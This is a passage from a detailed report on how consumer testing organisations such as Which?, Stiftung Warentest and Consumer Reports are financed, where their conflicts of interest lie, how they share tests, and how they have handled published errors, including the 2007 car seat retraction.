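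Chip.de defended the articles as journalism. The court accepted that the press may report test results, but found that the many shopping links had turned the articles into advertising. It also treated each product test as a database, which German law protects because of the money and work that go into compiling it. Chip.de had taken the most valuable part of each test by publishing the winners and their grades. Consumer Reports and Which? also earn commissions from links beside ratings, but they paid for the tests behind those ratings. Pfitzer warns that manufacturers and shops have an even weaker defence than chip.de, because their product pages exist to sell.

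### A fee that comes after the test

A manufacturer cannot use a licence fee to buy a better grade, because it pays the fee only after the grade is published. But the tester still has a conflict of interest, because it earns more from licences when more products win. Suppose it charges €7,000 per licence and half of the winners' makers buy one. With six winners, it can expect €21,000. If it lowers its threshold by two points and three more products qualify, it can expect €31,500, even if no manufacturer has asked for a favour.

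But having more winners makes the award less valuable. LG wants a tiebreaker, and the badge can't serve as one if most of its rivals carry it too. If the makers of only three of the nine winners bought a licence, the tester's licence income would fall back to €21,000. A tester planning for the next ten years therefore has a reason to stay strict, even though a gap in this year's budget would give its manager a reason to be lenient.

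Licence income can also affect which products a tester examines. If a manufacturer earns €100 on each washing machine, 70 extra sales pay for a €7,000 licence. If it earns 20 cents on each tube of hand cream, it needs 35,000 extra sales. A tester can therefore expect to sell licences more easily for washing machines. Readers also care more about expensive purchases, so the tests that sell licences are often the ones readers want. But a test can matter to readers and still bring in little licence income when a cheap product is dangerous or when most of the products are bad, because manufacturers don't pay to advertise a Don't Buy rating.

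New awards also raise income, because they give Which? more logos to sell. *Which? expands Most Reliable endorsement into home appliances*, in Housewares News, describes how Which? extended an award for cars to home appliances after the car award succeeded. The award may well be justified, since buyers have good reason to want to know which brands last.

Which?'s *Our statement of editorial independence* says that a separate team sells the licences and that editorial staff are not involved. This keeps salespeople from pressing reviewers about particular products. It does less to stop licence income from influencing thresholds and the choice of categories, because the managers who set the testing budget also know how much the licences bring in.

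Fixed fees prevent a company from bargaining. This matters most with a customer like LG, which could withdraw 29 products at once, much as an advertiser could cancel its advertisements. One of Mouse Print's readers feared this kind of boycott. CHOICE negotiates its fees, which leaves it more open to such pressure than VKI, whose price list applies to all its badges, whether "good" or "very good". The British magazine Ethical Consumer goes further than either by tying the fee for its label to the product's annual sales, so its income grows when the products it recommends sell well.

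Testers also publish their results whether or not anyone buys a licence, so a company cannot hide a bad grade by declining to pay. But readers cannot tell from one set of results whether the tester would have set a higher threshold if it sold no licences.

There seems to be no published study of whether grades became more generous after testers began to charge for licences. The count of 153 recommended SUVs can't show a change because there is no earlier figure to compare it with. Which? tells prospective customers that companies renew 68.7% of its licences, which suggests that companies find the logos worth the price, but isn't evidence that the grades are too generous.

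An outsider could look for leniency in the scores. Headphones need 72% to become a Best Buy at Which?, so an unusual number of models at 72% or 73%, with few at 70% or 71%, would suggest that someone had raised some scores to reach the threshold. Leniency in the threshold would be harder to detect, since a rising share of winners could also mean that products had improved. A tester could distinguish the two by keeping a few old winners and grading them again alongside new models.

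## How do testers pay for their work as subscriptions fall?

Licence fees are one of several kinds of income that help consumer testers make up for lost subscriptions. All three organisations are losing paying readers, as their accounts show:

| | Which? | Stiftung Warentest | Consumer Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial year | to June 2025 | 2023 | to May 2025 |
| Total income | £83.7 million | €64.5 million | $238 million |
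| Members or paid subscriptions | 500,063 | 576,926 | 4,590,452 |
| Change in one year | −4.1% | −2.4% | about −5% |

The counts are not quite comparable. Which? counts its members at the end of the year. Stiftung Warentest adds up its magazine and paid website subscriptions and takes the average for the year, so someone with two subscriptions may count twice.

Neither European organisation was close to failure. Which? spent £0.7 million more than it received, down from £4.3 million the year before, and Stiftung Warentest ended 2023 with a surplus of €3.7 million. But readers' payments did not cover either organisation's costs. Stiftung Warentest's readers paid €50.2 million for magazines, website content and books, while the foundation spent €60.7 million. It covered the difference with licence fees and investment returns. Which? had a larger shortfall in readers' payments and covered it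 mostly with money from companies.

### Why it is hard to sell test results

A test costs the same however many people read it, so when a subscriber leaves, Stiftung Warentest saves paper and postage but still has to pay the laboratory. In 2023 the foundation spent €7.3 million on its investigations, not counting its own staff. Even if all of this had gone on the 133 product tests, the average would have been just under €55,000 per test. That is about €55 per reader if 1,000 people read the test, or 55 cents if 100,000 do. The foundation's staff costs of €30.8 million, about half of its spending, also depend little on the number of readers.

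Large testers have a big advantage because they can spread the cost of testing over more members. Consumer Reports puts the cost of its testing at $33 million a year, about 14% of its revenue, or $7 per member. An organisation with half a million members would need $66 from each of them to do the same amount of testing, which is more than Consumer Reports' total revenue per member of about $52.

Many people get the results without paying. In 2023, Stiftung Warentest sold an average of 312,000 copies of each issue of its main magazine, *test*, but each issue had 2.72 million readers, or almost nine per copy, according to a readership survey. The news agency dpa sent out more than 140 reports on the foundation's tests that year, and the foundation counted 19,000 online articles about its work. It encourages this coverage, and its experts gave 820 radio and television interviews that year. Publicity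 serves its charitable purpose and keeps its name familiar, but someone who hears on the radio which vacuum cleaner won may see no reason to buy the full results. Which? has a similar problem. It had 3.2 million sign-ups to its free newsletters in 2025, more than six for each paying member.

Most people need a washing machine test only about once a decade, which makes it hard to keep them as subscribers. Among readers who bought single articles on Stiftung Warentest's website in 2023, the most popular subjects were vacuum cleaners, mattresses and washing machines. Website subscribers were most interested in savings rates and investment funds, with smartphones third. Savings rates change so often that the foundation updated its tables every day, so savers have a reason to keep paying that someone who has just bought a mattress does not. A tester that depends on subscriptions may therefore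 put more effort into financial products, even if bad mattresses do more harm.

Testers also depend on search engines to bring them new customers. In 2023, before AI-written answers became common in German searches, almost 70% of the 72 million visits to Stiftung Warentest's website came from unpaid search results. An AI system can find the winner of a test in a press report and name it in its answer, so the person who asked never sees the tester's subscription offer.

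If AI answers halved the visits that Stiftung Warentest's website gets from search engines, its total visits would fall by about 35%. If sales of single articles fell in proportion, the organisation would lose about €1.1 million a year, which it could probably absorb. Its subscriptions might suffer more in the long run, because it recruits many subscribers through the website, including 28% of those who subscribed to its financial magazine in 2023.

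Which? reported in 2025 that the growing use of AI had significantly changed how people find reviews, and that it expected the shift to continue. But its membership fell at the same rate as the year before, so AI does not seem to have sped up the losses by June 2025. Ethical Consumer (2026) also mentions difficulties with AI and search, but reports strong renewals and new subscriptions in the year to March 2026. Neither publisher says how many visits it has lost to AI, so it is hard to tell how serious the problem is.

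### Fewer magazines, more website subscriptions

Stiftung Warentest has replaced part of its lost print circulation with subscriptions to its website:

| | 2014 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of *test* sold per issue | 438,000 | 312,000 |
| Copies of *Finanztest* sold per issue | 219,000 | 201,000 |
| Paid website subscriptions | 32,000 | 109,000 |
| Income from paid website content | €3.6 million | €8.3 million |

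*Finanztest*, the financial magazine, lost only 8% of its circulation in those nine years, while *test* lost 29%. Single-copy sales of *test* fell fastest, from 52,000 per issue to 22,000. According to the foundation's latest figures, these trends have continued.

A website subscriber may be worth almost as much to the foundation as a print reader. In 2023 website subscriptions brought in €5.0 million, or about €49 each. The main magazine earned about €74 for each copy of its average circulation, but the foundation spent €10.6 million on printing and distributing all its publications, or at most €21 a year per magazine copy. That leaves at least €53 for a print reader, only slightly more than for a website subscriber. The foundation's problem is that it has gained only 77,000 website subscriptions while losing 144,000 magazine sales.

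Stiftung Warentest's income from *test* rose by 1.2% in 2023 although the magazine sold 6.4% fewer copies. The foundation therefore earned about 8% more per copy, probably because it raised the price. Price increases can offset falling circulation for several years, but each one gives some readers a reason to cancel. *test* gained 31,412 new subscribers in 2023, almost as many as the year before, yet its average number of subscriptions fell by about 19,000, so roughly 50,000 subscribers, or one in six, must have left. The foundation blamed the weak economy for the cancellations. It had already noted in its report for 2022 that *test* was losing more subscribers than planned.

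Replacing subscribers who leave is expensive too. In 2023 the foundation gained about 87,000 new subscriptions to its two magazines and its website, and spent €3.2 million on marketing, not counting staff costs. That is up to €37 for each new subscription, or about three quarters of what a website subscriber pays in a year. A subscriber who stays for only a few months may bring in less than they cost to recruit.

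The budget for investigations fell by 8% in 2023, from €7.9 million to €7.3 million, while staff costs rose by 8% after a pay settlement. Julia Bönisch, who runs the foundation, mentions rising test costs in her foreword to the annual report. If laboratories charged more and the foundation paid them less in total, it presumably bought less testing. A few expensive tests can change the total, so one year's fall doesn't establish a trend. But a tester can cut its laboratory budget faster than its payroll, and readers will hardly notice if a test covers 12 products instead of 15.

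Some of the money for tests comes from publications that contain no tests. The foundation's best-selling book in 2023 was a set of forms and advice for planning ahead for illness and death. It sold nearly 77,000 copies that year and has sold a million in about ten years. All the foundation's books together brought in €4.7 million, 7% of its income. Readers pay for these books, so the income creates no conflict of interest with manufacturers, but editors who work on them have less time to write about products.

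### More money from companies

Which? has been trying to diversify its income for several years, and its *Annual Report* (2024) describes this as a way to secure its long-term finances. The Charity Commission's *Financial history Consumers' Association* shows that Which?'s trading income, which includes subscriptions, fell every year from £90.5 million in the year to June 2020 to £81.5 million in 2024. Total spending rose from £83.5 million to £87.4 million over the same period, and a surplus of £7.7 million became a deficit of £4.3 million.

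In the year to June 2025, Which? cut its spending to £84.4 million while its trading income stayed at £81.5 million. It had started the year with fewer employees and had reduced its technology costs. British consumer prices had risen by more than a quarter in five years, and after inflation, trading income was nearly 30% lower than in 2020.

Trading income was stable because companies replaced what readers no longer paid. Non-subscription revenue rose from £18 million to £21 million, so subscription revenue must have fallen from about £63.5 million to £60.5 million. If both continued to change by £3 million a year, subscriptions would bring in less than half of trading income by the year to June 2032. This is a simple extrapolation, and Which? may well find new members before then, although it did not increase its membership in 2024–25 as it had hoped.

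A tester's independence depends on how many companies supply this income and how much each of them pays. Which? members pay an average of about £121 a year in subscriptions, so no single member can put pressure on the organisation. If ten companies supplied the £21 million equally, losing one would cost Which? as much as losing 17,000 members. If 1,000 companies did, losing one would cost as much as losing about 170 members. To reassure readers, a tester could publish the share of its income that comes from its largest commercial partner.

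Stiftung Warentest's licence income is spread across many contracts. In 2023 companies signed 545, and the foundation earned €5.7 million from licences, 9% of its total income. The most expensive licence on its price list cost €65,200 for three years, or about 0.1% of one year's total income. A manufacturer with several winning products might buy more than one licence, but it would still be a small customer.

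The foundation nevertheless needs the licence money as a whole. It lost €3.1 million in 2023 before investment income. Without licences it would have lost €8.9 million, more than the €6.9 million its investments returned. New contracts fell by 13% in a year, though licence income fell by only 5%. It is hard to say whether fewer companies wanted the logo or fewer products qualified. The foundation also has to spend some of the money protecting the logo's value. In 2023 it bought and retested 72 products to check that manufacturers had not changed them since the test, and found no changes that required it to cancel a licence.

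Licences, unlike subscriptions, earn a tester money even if shoppers never visit its website. By the time a shopper sees a Best Buy logo on a kettle, Which? has already been paid. When Which? described how AI was changing the search for reviews, it said it was increasingly reaching people through the businesses it recommends. Like a press report, the logo gives shoppers part of the result for free, but the company pays for the logo, and shoppers see only the good results.

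Which? is also changing what it sells to readers. It has introduced a 30-day pass, offers incentives to subscribe for a full year and has tested extra benefits with more than 70,000 members. The pass suits somebody who only needs help replacing a broken washing machine. But some people who would have paid for a year, perhaps because they forgot to cancel, may now pay for only a month. Which? is also exploring advice on health products and retirement, which people may want more often than advice on appliances.

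*Consumers' Association*, the organisation's entry in the official charity register, lists £63.3 million for "raising funds" and £21.1 million for charitable activities. The first figure includes the costs of the commercial company that publishes the magazines and sells the subscriptions, so it does not mean that three quarters of the money went on appeals for donations. After these costs, about £18 million of trading income was left for the charity's own work, such as research and campaigns. Which? expects its company to pass less to the charity in the following year because it is investing in new products and services. If those investments fail, the charity will have to cut back its campaigns or draw on its savings.

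### An endowment instead of a yearly grant

For decades the German government paid Stiftung Warentest a yearly grant, partly to compensate it for carrying no advertising. The grant fell from about €5.5 million in 2014 to €0.5 million in 2023, the last year it was paid, when it made up less than 1% of the foundation's income. Meanwhile the state built up an endowment, which the foundation invests and whose capital it has to preserve. The endowment had reached its full size of €180 million by the end of 2022.

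The main benefit of the endowment is that the foundation already holds the money, so the government can no longer threaten to cut it. A yearly grant needs approval in each budget, so a minister who disliked a test of German cars, or a member of parliament with a large manufacturer in the constituency, could have asked for a cut. There may never have been such a threat, but a foundation that has to ask for money every year has a reason to avoid offending whoever approves it. The government still appoints the supervisory board, for four years at a time, and could choose more obedient members. That would take longer than cutting a grant, and the press would probably notice.

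In return the foundation now depends on financial markets. In 2023 it earned €6.9 million on investments of about €210 million, or 3.3%. The endowment and the reserve that protects its value together came to €201 million at the end of the year. With inflation at 2%, the foundation would have to keep back €4.0 million a year to preserve their purchasing power. That would leave €2.9 million of the 2023 investment income to spend, slightly less than the foundation's operating loss of €3.1 million.

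The balance sheet confirms that the year was tighter than the €3.7 million surplus suggests. The foundation added €5.3 million to the reserve that protects the endowment, so its other reserves fell by €1.6 million to €11.3 million. If they kept falling at that rate, they would run out in about seven years. Even the €5.3 million did not fully make up for inflation in 2023, when German consumer prices rose by almost 6%.

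The endowment also makes the foundation an investor in the markets it covers. *Finanztest* rates more than 23,000 funds, and the foundation has €210 million of its own to invest. The annual report does not list individual investments. If the foundation owned shares in a fund it rated, readers would have a right to know, even though one more investor would not affect the price of a large fund.

Few testers could fund themselves from an endowment alone. Stiftung Warentest would have needed another €1.5 billion in its endowment, at the same rate of return, to replace the €50.2 million its readers paid in 2023, even without setting anything aside for inflation. A new tester, including an evaluator of AI models, would be lucky to receive a small fraction of that. Stiftung Warentest's existing endowment can cover a moderate loss each year, which gives the foundation time to adapt when subscriptions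 fall.

### Testers and ventures that ran into trouble

Consumers' Research had been smaller than its competitor, Consumers Union, for four decades when it changed hands in 1981. It stopped testing soon afterwards. A smaller tester pays as much for each test but has fewer subscribers to share the cost, so it must charge more, test less or find other income. This disadvantage probably contributed to the decline of Consumers' Research.

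Öko-Test, the German magazine whose logo was at the centre of the court cases on unlicensed advertising, is a company with shareholders. Its *Jahresabschluss zum Geschäftsjahr vom 01.01.2024 bis zum 31.12.2024* shows accumulated losses of €4.2 million at the end of 2024, which had used up most of the €5.8 million that shareholders had put in. Öko-Test has returned to profit, making €0.58 million in 2023 and €0.53 million in 2024. At the 2024 rate, it would need another eight years to make up the old losses.

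The magazine had an average of 12 employees in 2024, compared with 376 at Stiftung Warentest in 2023. It pays an affiliated company about €3.5 million a year under a licensing and distribution contract. Its accounts are included in those of Deutsche Druck- und Verlagsgesellschaft, the media holding company of Germany's Social Democratic Party. Readers who care about a tester's independence may want to know who owns it as well as who advertises with it.

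Which? once ran its own mortgage advice business and later closed it. A trusted adviser can earn far more from a mortgage than from a magazine, but such a business needs its own trained advisers, and the tester bears the loss if too few customers come. Which? now prefers partnerships in new fields. For its home energy planning tool, it worked with a company called Snugg, which let it offer the service "without having to build a service from scratch". Partnerships cost less to start and end, but they tie the tester's reputation to a company it does not control.

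Ethical Consumer shows that a publisher of ratings can get by on a very small profit. It made a trading surplus of £44,010 in the year to March 2026, or £25,927 after paying interest on its members' shares. It rates companies mainly on published information about their conduct, so it doesn't have to buy products such as washing machines and test how long they last. It also accepts advertising and sells a Best Buy label, and both brought in good money that year. A laboratory tester could not copy this model without giving up either most of its measurements or its ban on advertising.

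### How consumer organisations share the cost of a test

A phone sold in Berlin is largely the same as one sold in Brussels, so two magazines that test it separately pay twice for much the same measurements. International Consumer Research and Testing (ICRT), an association of consumer organisations that test products, helps its members share the cost. Those covering the same product can plan a joint test, hire a laboratory together and divide the bill. One member may take the lead, and an employee of Stiftung Warentest, for example, runs the camera tests.

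ICRT also has working groups made up of its members' employees. Each group covers a type of product, such as household appliances, food or connected devices, or a shared task, such as tracking which models are on sale. In 2023 Stiftung Warentest took part in joint tests of cameras, smartphones, smartwatches, antivirus software, loudspeakers, headphones, televisions, routers, child car seats and fridges. Manufacturers sell most of these products in much the same form in many countries. Stiftung Warentest gains less from a foreign partner when it tests sausages or opticians.

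As an imaginary example of what a joint test can save, suppose it costs €40,000 to develop a test programme and set up the laboratory, plus €3,000 to buy and test each phone. One organisation with €100,000 can test 20 phones. Ten organisations together can test 100 phones for €340,000, or €34,000 per organisation. Each pays about a third as much and gets five times as many results. Some of the ICRT programmes that Stiftung Warentest joins cover more than 100 products a year. The foundation says that for many product groups, the programmes let it include nearly every relevant model on the market.

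The partners share measurements but can grade them separately, so a British and a German magazine can each keep their own scales and knockout rules. This makes it harder for readers to see that both magazines are relying on the same laboratory test. Someone who finds the same phone near the top in both may think two independent tests have confirmed its quality.

The main risk of pooling is that no one repeats the test. If a laboratory charges ten phones with a faulty cable in a joint test, the wrong results can reach readers in a dozen countries instead of one, and no partner has its own measurements that would reveal the mistake. Partners can reduce the risk by sending a few products to a second laboratory. In the example above, repeating the test on five of the 100 phones would add about €15,000 to a bill of €340,000, if the second laboratory were already equipped for it.

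Separate tests can also confuse readers. In 2023 Stiftung Warentest judged mineral oil residues in butter very differently from Öko-Test, and many readers wrote to ask which test they could trust. A joint test would have settled any dispute about how much oil was in the butter, though the two magazines could still have disagreed about how harmful it was.

Manufacturers also have more to gain from designing a product to do well in a joint test, because a good result can help sales in many countries instead of one. Partners therefore have more reason than a single magazine to vary their methods from time to time. They must also check that a model is the same in every country, because a manufacturer may use different software or components under one name. A unit bought in Spain would then be a poor guide for a buyer in Denmark.

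Organisations can also share results without planning a test together. In 2023 the Austrian association VKI published the results of 29 investigations by Germany's Stiftung Warentest in its magazine, *Konsument*. Austria and Germany share a language and many brands, so VKI can offer its readers far more tests than it could pay for alone.

Testers can also share the cost of developing new methods. From 2019 to 2023, Stiftung Warentest and ten other organisations worked on an EU-funded project to develop a method for testing whether electrical goods fail too early. Stiftung Warentest now uses that method in its endurance tests of washing machines. Public money threatens independence less here than in an ordinary test, because the project produced a method and did not rank brands.

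Falling subscriptions in one country can make testing more expensive in others. If two of ten partners can no longer afford a joint test, the remaining eight must each pay 25% more to test the same number of phones. If they keep their budgets unchanged, they can afford to test only 77 of the 100 phones in the example above. Large organisations can absorb such an increase more easily than small ones, which may be able to cover phones only through joint tests.

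## What happens when a published result is wrong?

A joint test can spread one laboratory's mistake to a dozen countries, but a single magazine with millions of readers can do similar damage. In January 2007 Consumer Reports told American parents that most infant car seats gave poor protection in a crash. It withdrew the article two weeks later, because its side-impact tests had simulated collisions at about twice the speed it had claimed. Unlike the first verdict on the Tesla Model 3's brakes, this result was already wrong when it was published.

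### A crash at the wrong speed

The federal standard for child seats covered only a frontal crash at 30 mph. The government tested cars at higher speeds, 35 mph from the front and about 38 mph from the side, and Consumer Reports wanted to know how infant seats would perform in crashes like those. It hired Calspan, a laboratory in Buffalo, New York, to run the tests on a sled, a moving platform that imitates the jolt of a crash.

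Edmunds' *Are Infants Safe in Their Car Seats* reports that seven of the 12 seats failed the frontal test and eight failed the side test, four of them by coming off their bases. Consumer Reports concluded that only two were worth buying. The Evenflo Discovery also failed a repeat of the frontal test at 30 mph, so Consumer Reports rated it "Not Acceptable" and asked for a recall.

The mistake was that Calspan jolted the child seats to 38 mph, when Consumer Reports meant to simulate a 38 mph side collision. Fitzgerald (2007) explains in *Consumer Reports vows to do better* that a car struck from the side absorbs part of the momentum and moves off at about half the speed of the car that hit it. A 38 mph collision therefore jolts a child seat to about 19 mph, and a jolt to 38 mph corresponds to a collision at about 76 mph. Because energy rises with the square of speed, the seats had to withstand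 roughly four times as much energy as Consumer Reports intended.

NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, worked this out from Consumer Reports' own data. It also tested the same seats under conditions representing a 38.5 mph collision, and they stayed in their bases. Consumer Reports received the agency's information on Tuesday night and Wednesday morning, and withdrew the article on Thursday, 18 January. Baby Bargains (2007), a guide for parents, reprinted the statements from both sides.

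Consumer Reports then sent letters and e-mails to nearly six million subscribers. Consumerist, a consumer news site, said it was the first time the magazine had retracted an article. To find the cause, the organisation hired Kennerly Digges, a former director of vehicle safety research at NHTSA, and Brian O'Neill, a former president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. They read the project's documents and interviewed staff at Consumer Reports, the laboratory and NHTSA. They mainly blamed the decision to develop a side-impact test without much outside advice.

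The organisation announced new rules in a press release on 20 March (The Auto Channel, *Consumer Reports Strengthens its Policies*, 2007). It would consult academics, government and industry on major new test methods. It would tell readers whenever it used an outside laboratory, which it had done for 11% of the previous year's tests. It would sometimes hire a specialist to check that laboratory's work, or have a second laboratory repeat the test. Staff would examine findings more closely when they did not match experience on the road. Jim Guest, the president, would personally approve any report that called a product "Not Acceptable" or cast doubt on a whole product group.

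Consumer Reports retested the seats for its June issue, but only to the 30 mph frontal standard, and all of them passed. Parents still had no reliable answer about faster crashes. Consumer Reports says its newer method uses a frontal speed of 35 mph and a test bench with the cushions and hardware of a real car seat. It now ranks seats from "basic" to "best" by how much protection they may add beyond what the law requires.

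### The Evenflo Discovery after the retraction

NHTSA publicly praised the withdrawal but kept examining the Discovery. The Safety Record's *How Consumer's Union Shocking Child Seat Tests Forced the Recall* describes this examination using documents that its publisher, a safety consultancy critical of NHTSA, obtained by suing the agency. Starting in February 2007, NHTSA put child seats in cars it was already using for side-impact crash tests. In 38 tests, a seat came off its base four times, and it was a Discovery each time.

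Evenflo replied that this was not a safety defect. In December NHTSA arranged another crash test and invited two Evenflo representatives to check how the technicians had fastened the seats. Both were satisfied, but in the test one Discovery separated completely from its base and landed face down on the floor with its dummy. On 1 February 2008 Evenflo recalled 1.1 million seats. In its letter to owners, Evenflo (2008) acknowledged that the seat could separate from its base in severe side collisions, though the company still denied that the model was defective.

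Consumer Reports had been right to worry about the Discovery seat, but its published tests did not show why. The side test was far too violent, and nobody reproduced the frontal failure at 30 mph. NHTSA's check was also incomplete. The Discovery had stayed on its base in a sled test at the right speed, but it came off in real cars. Parents who took the retraction as proof that the seat was safe would have been mistaken.

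### Minerals in dog food

In 1998 Consumer Reports wrote that some dog foods lacked essential nutrients, but it soon withdrew the claim. An official blamed "a systemic error" in measuring potassium, calcium and magnesium, according to an Associated Press article in Claims Journal (2007).

Random errors make some readings too high and others too low, so a laboratory can reduce their effect by repeating the measurement and taking the average. A systematic error pushes every reading the same way, and repeating the measurement only makes the wrong number look more certain. Suppose a dog food needs at least 0.60% calcium and contains 0.70%, but the laboratory's readings are all 20% too low. The food will measure 0.56% every time and appear deficient. The ranking of brands wouldn't reveal the error, because every reading is low by the same fraction and the order is still correct. The laboratory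 can find such an error by measuring a sample whose calcium content is already known.

### Counting the price of a hybrid twice

The mistake of 2006 was in the arithmetic. In its April issue, Consumer Reports compared six hybrid cars with similar petrol cars over five years and 75,000 miles, and concluded that none of the hybrids saved enough to make up for its higher price. A subscriber copied the magazine's figures for the Honda Civic into a post on an electric vehicle forum:

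| Hybrid Civic compared with petrol Civic | Extra cost over five years |
|---|---|
| Purchase price | $4,000 |
| Sales tax | $300 |
| Tax credit | −$2,100 |
| Fuel | −$1,700 |
| Insurance | −$300 |
| Maintenance | $100 |
| Depreciation | $2,900 |
| Financing | $500 |
| Total | $3,700 |

Someone who pays $4,000 more for a car and loses $2,900 of that in depreciation gets the other $1,100 back when they sell it. The extra cost is $2,900, but the table includes both the $4,000 and the $2,900, which add up to $6,900. Without the $4,000, the table's overall total becomes a saving of $300, which matches the figure Consumer Reports published in its correction.

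Readers found this mistake quickly. One wrote on 4 March to the magazine, which published a correction by 7 March, the day the issue reached newsstands. *Consumer Reports Admits Error* (Tempus, 2006), a discussion among Prius owners, includes the reader's account and a newspaper story about the correction.

Automotive Fleet's *Consumer Reports Corrects Findings on Prius, Civic Hybrid* (2006) reported that, after the correction, the Toyota Prius cost about $400 less than its petrol counterpart, while the other four hybrids still cost $1,900 to $5,500 more than theirs. Consumer Reports said the error did not affect its main message, that most hybrids do not save money in the first few years. That was true, but the correction cut the estimated extra cost of a Toyota Highlander hybrid, originally $13,300, by at least $7,800.

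### Corrections and disputes elsewhere

Stiftung Warentest took much longer to correct a smoke detector rating. It rated a Pyrexx model "poor" in 2020 and withdrew the rating years later because unsuitable test conditions had put the detector at a disadvantage. Euro Security's *When tests become a matter of market power* (2026), a security trade press commentary, discusses the Frankfurt court ruling that followed. Before Stiftung Warentest withdrew the rating, owners may have replaced detectors that worked.

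The Australian organisation CHOICE faces a similar accusation about a Smeg fridge it criticised for unstable temperatures. ChannelNews' *Consumers Give CHOICE Their Own Shonky Award* alleges that CHOICE's testers put the temperature probes in the wrong place and that CHOICE did not widely publicise the mistake. The site is hostile to CHOICE, and the engineers who cleared the fridge were working for Smeg, so these allegations need better evidence.

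Which? does not seem to have had a retraction as well known as the one over car seats. This is only weak evidence that its tests are more accurate, since a tester that corrected its articles quietly would also have no well-known retraction.

Sometimes critics dispute the criterion rather than the measurement. In April 2025 a German beekeepers' association, DBIB (2025), attacked Stiftung Warentest's honey test, in which a honey from the supermarket Lidl came third and one from Aldi Nord came fifth. The beekeepers argued that these honeys should have been excluded or failed on taste, because tasters could not say what was typical of a blend from several continents without knowing exactly where it came from. Beekeepers compete with cheap blends, so they have an interest in the result. Still, whether a honey should taste typical of its origin or only be free of faults is a matter of judgement,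 which repeating the tasting would not settle.

### Which safeguard catches which error?

| Cause | Sending makers the measured values | Second laboratory | Published methods | Retest on newly bought units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong conditions (car seats) | Yes, if the tester also states the conditions | Sometimes | Yes | No |
| Faulty measurement (dog food) | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Not at the same laboratory |
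| Wrong calculation (hybrids) | No | No | Yes, with the figures | No |
| Unrepresentative unit | Often | Only with another unit | No | Yes |
| Disputed criterion (honey) | No | No | Shows the disagreement | No |

To catch the car seat error, a second laboratory would have needed to know that the test was meant to reproduce what happens to a seat when another car hits the side at 38 mph, and then work out the sled speed for itself. If Consumer Reports had passed on Calspan's procedure instead, the second laboratory would also have run the sled at 38 mph and confirmed the wrong result.

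Sending values to manufacturers would not have caught the mistake in the hybrid table, which was made in adding up the costs. At Stiftung Warentest, it would also miss errors made in turning measurements into grades, because suppliers see the values but not the grades. Readers could check the hybrid table because the magazine had printed every line of it.

A retest on new units shows whether the first unit was unusual. The Washington Times (2007) reported that Evenflo had run 17 tests on randomly purchased Discovery seats within a week, and that every seat met the federal standards. If a tenth of the seats were faulty, all 17 tests would still produce a pass about one time in six.

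Testers should also note when each unit was made. In 2010, two samples of another Evenflo seat, the Maestro, cracked in a simulated 30 mph frontal crash. Consumer Reports (2010) found that both were made before April, and that seats made later had a modified design and passed. The bad result was correct only for the older seats, but a tester that bought only a new Maestro would have missed the danger to families who already owned an old one.

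### Does secrecy make errors likelier?

Consumer Reports had long limited its contact with government and industry to protect its independence, and this probably contributed to the car seat error. Its misunderstanding with Calspan lasted through the whole project. O'Neill told Fitzgerald that the staff had mistaken a very complicated test for a simple one. Engineers who ran side-impact tests for a living would have had a good chance of noticing that the sled speed was wrong.

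Testers can discuss their methods and still buy anonymously, as Stiftung Warentest does. Guest promised to consult outsiders while developing a method, but not to show them the final version or the results before publication. This protects the results from pressure, but advisers who see only an early plan cannot notice that a laboratory has misread the final one. At Stiftung Warentest, suppliers whose products it tests can still object when they receive the measured values. According to BDI, the foundation also gives them the finished article on request one day before it goes on sale, but that is too late for a new measurement.

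Consultation can also fail to prevent errors. Stiftung Warentest normally consults experts and suppliers, and its smoke detector test still went wrong. Consumer Reports showed NHTSA its crash videos in December 2006, after finishing the issue but before publishing it. Former staff recall that the officials asked few questions.

Outside experts may also have their own positions to defend. NHTSA investigated the Discovery seat in 2004 and closed the case after four months. It knew of 56 crashes in which the seat had come off its base and eight infants had died, but concluded that most of the crashes were too severe for the seat to be at fault. If Consumer Reports had published only what the agency already accepted, it would not have questioned the seat. Sally Greenberg, then a lawyer at Consumer Reports, told The Safety Record that the organisation became "a bit gun shy" about testing after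 the retraction.

### What a good correction contains

Readers who may have acted on a wrong result first need to know what to do now. The car seat notice handled this well by reminding parents that any child seat is safer than none and asking them to suspend judgement on individual models. The reminder mattered because, as NHTSA's administrator pointed out, the original article could have frightened some parents out of using a seat at all.

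A correction should also state what was wrong and which results still stand. Consumer Reports' first notice mentioned only "a substantive issue" with the speed of the side tests, while NHTSA gave the actual speed the same day. Consumer Reports had known of the problem for less than two days, so its caution was reasonable, and it explained the error fully in its May issue. But it withdrew the frontal results along with the side results, although, according to The Safety Record, NHTSA had found no fault with how the laboratory ran the frontal tests.

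The correction also has to reach the people who saw the mistake. Consumer Reports could write to its subscribers, but not to the millions of others who had heard about the car seats on the news. The best place to correct the mistake for them is the original article, which they may find through a search years later. In 2006 the magazine put a corrected version of the hybrid article online, and readers in the Tempus discussion complained that they could find no note saying it had changed. Anyone who had decided against a Prius the week before would have found different numbers with no explanation, while the printed issue stayed on sale with the old ones. A dated, three-sentence note at the top could have given the old figure, the new figure and the reason for the change.

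## Can a manufacturer win in court over a bad rating?

A manufacturer can sue over a bad rating, but it rarely wins. None of the four American suits described here ended with an order for Consumer Reports to pay damages. Companies have done somewhat better in Germany, where courts have forbidden Stiftung Warentest to repeat particular statements. In April 2026, a German appeal court held it liable in principle for the consequences of a faulty test.

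### What "actual malice" means

An American company that sues over a rating usually claims product disparagement, meaning that a false statement about its product cost it money. In the cases below, the company also had to prove "actual malice", which means that the publisher knew the statement was false, or seriously doubted it and published it anyway. Ill will is not part of the definition. The evidence of actual malice must be "clear and convincing", whereas in most civil cases a claim only has to be more likely true than not.

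The Supreme Court introduced this rule in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) to protect people who criticise public officials. It is less certain that the rule covers criticism of products. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which defends journalists' legal rights, notes that the Court did not directly address this question in the Bose case because Bose had not contested the standard on appeal. The appeal court in the Suzuki case declined to decide the question.

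Some lawyers want a standard that is easier for companies to meet. The Washington Legal Foundation, which supported Suzuki, argued in *Court Asked to Let Businesses Protect Their Good Name From False Reports* (2000) that a company should only have to prove negligence, meaning that the tester was careless. A maker of the infant car seats that Consumer Reports mistakenly tested at twice the intended speed might have had a good case under that rule, but it would have had almost no case under the actual malice rule because the magazine did not know about the mistake.

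The group also argued that consumers are harmed when companies cannot defend their products. This is reasonable, since a careless test can lead buyers to avoid a good product. But careful testers also make mistakes, and a jury that knows a result was wrong may too readily conclude that the tester was careless.

### Bose and the wandering instruments

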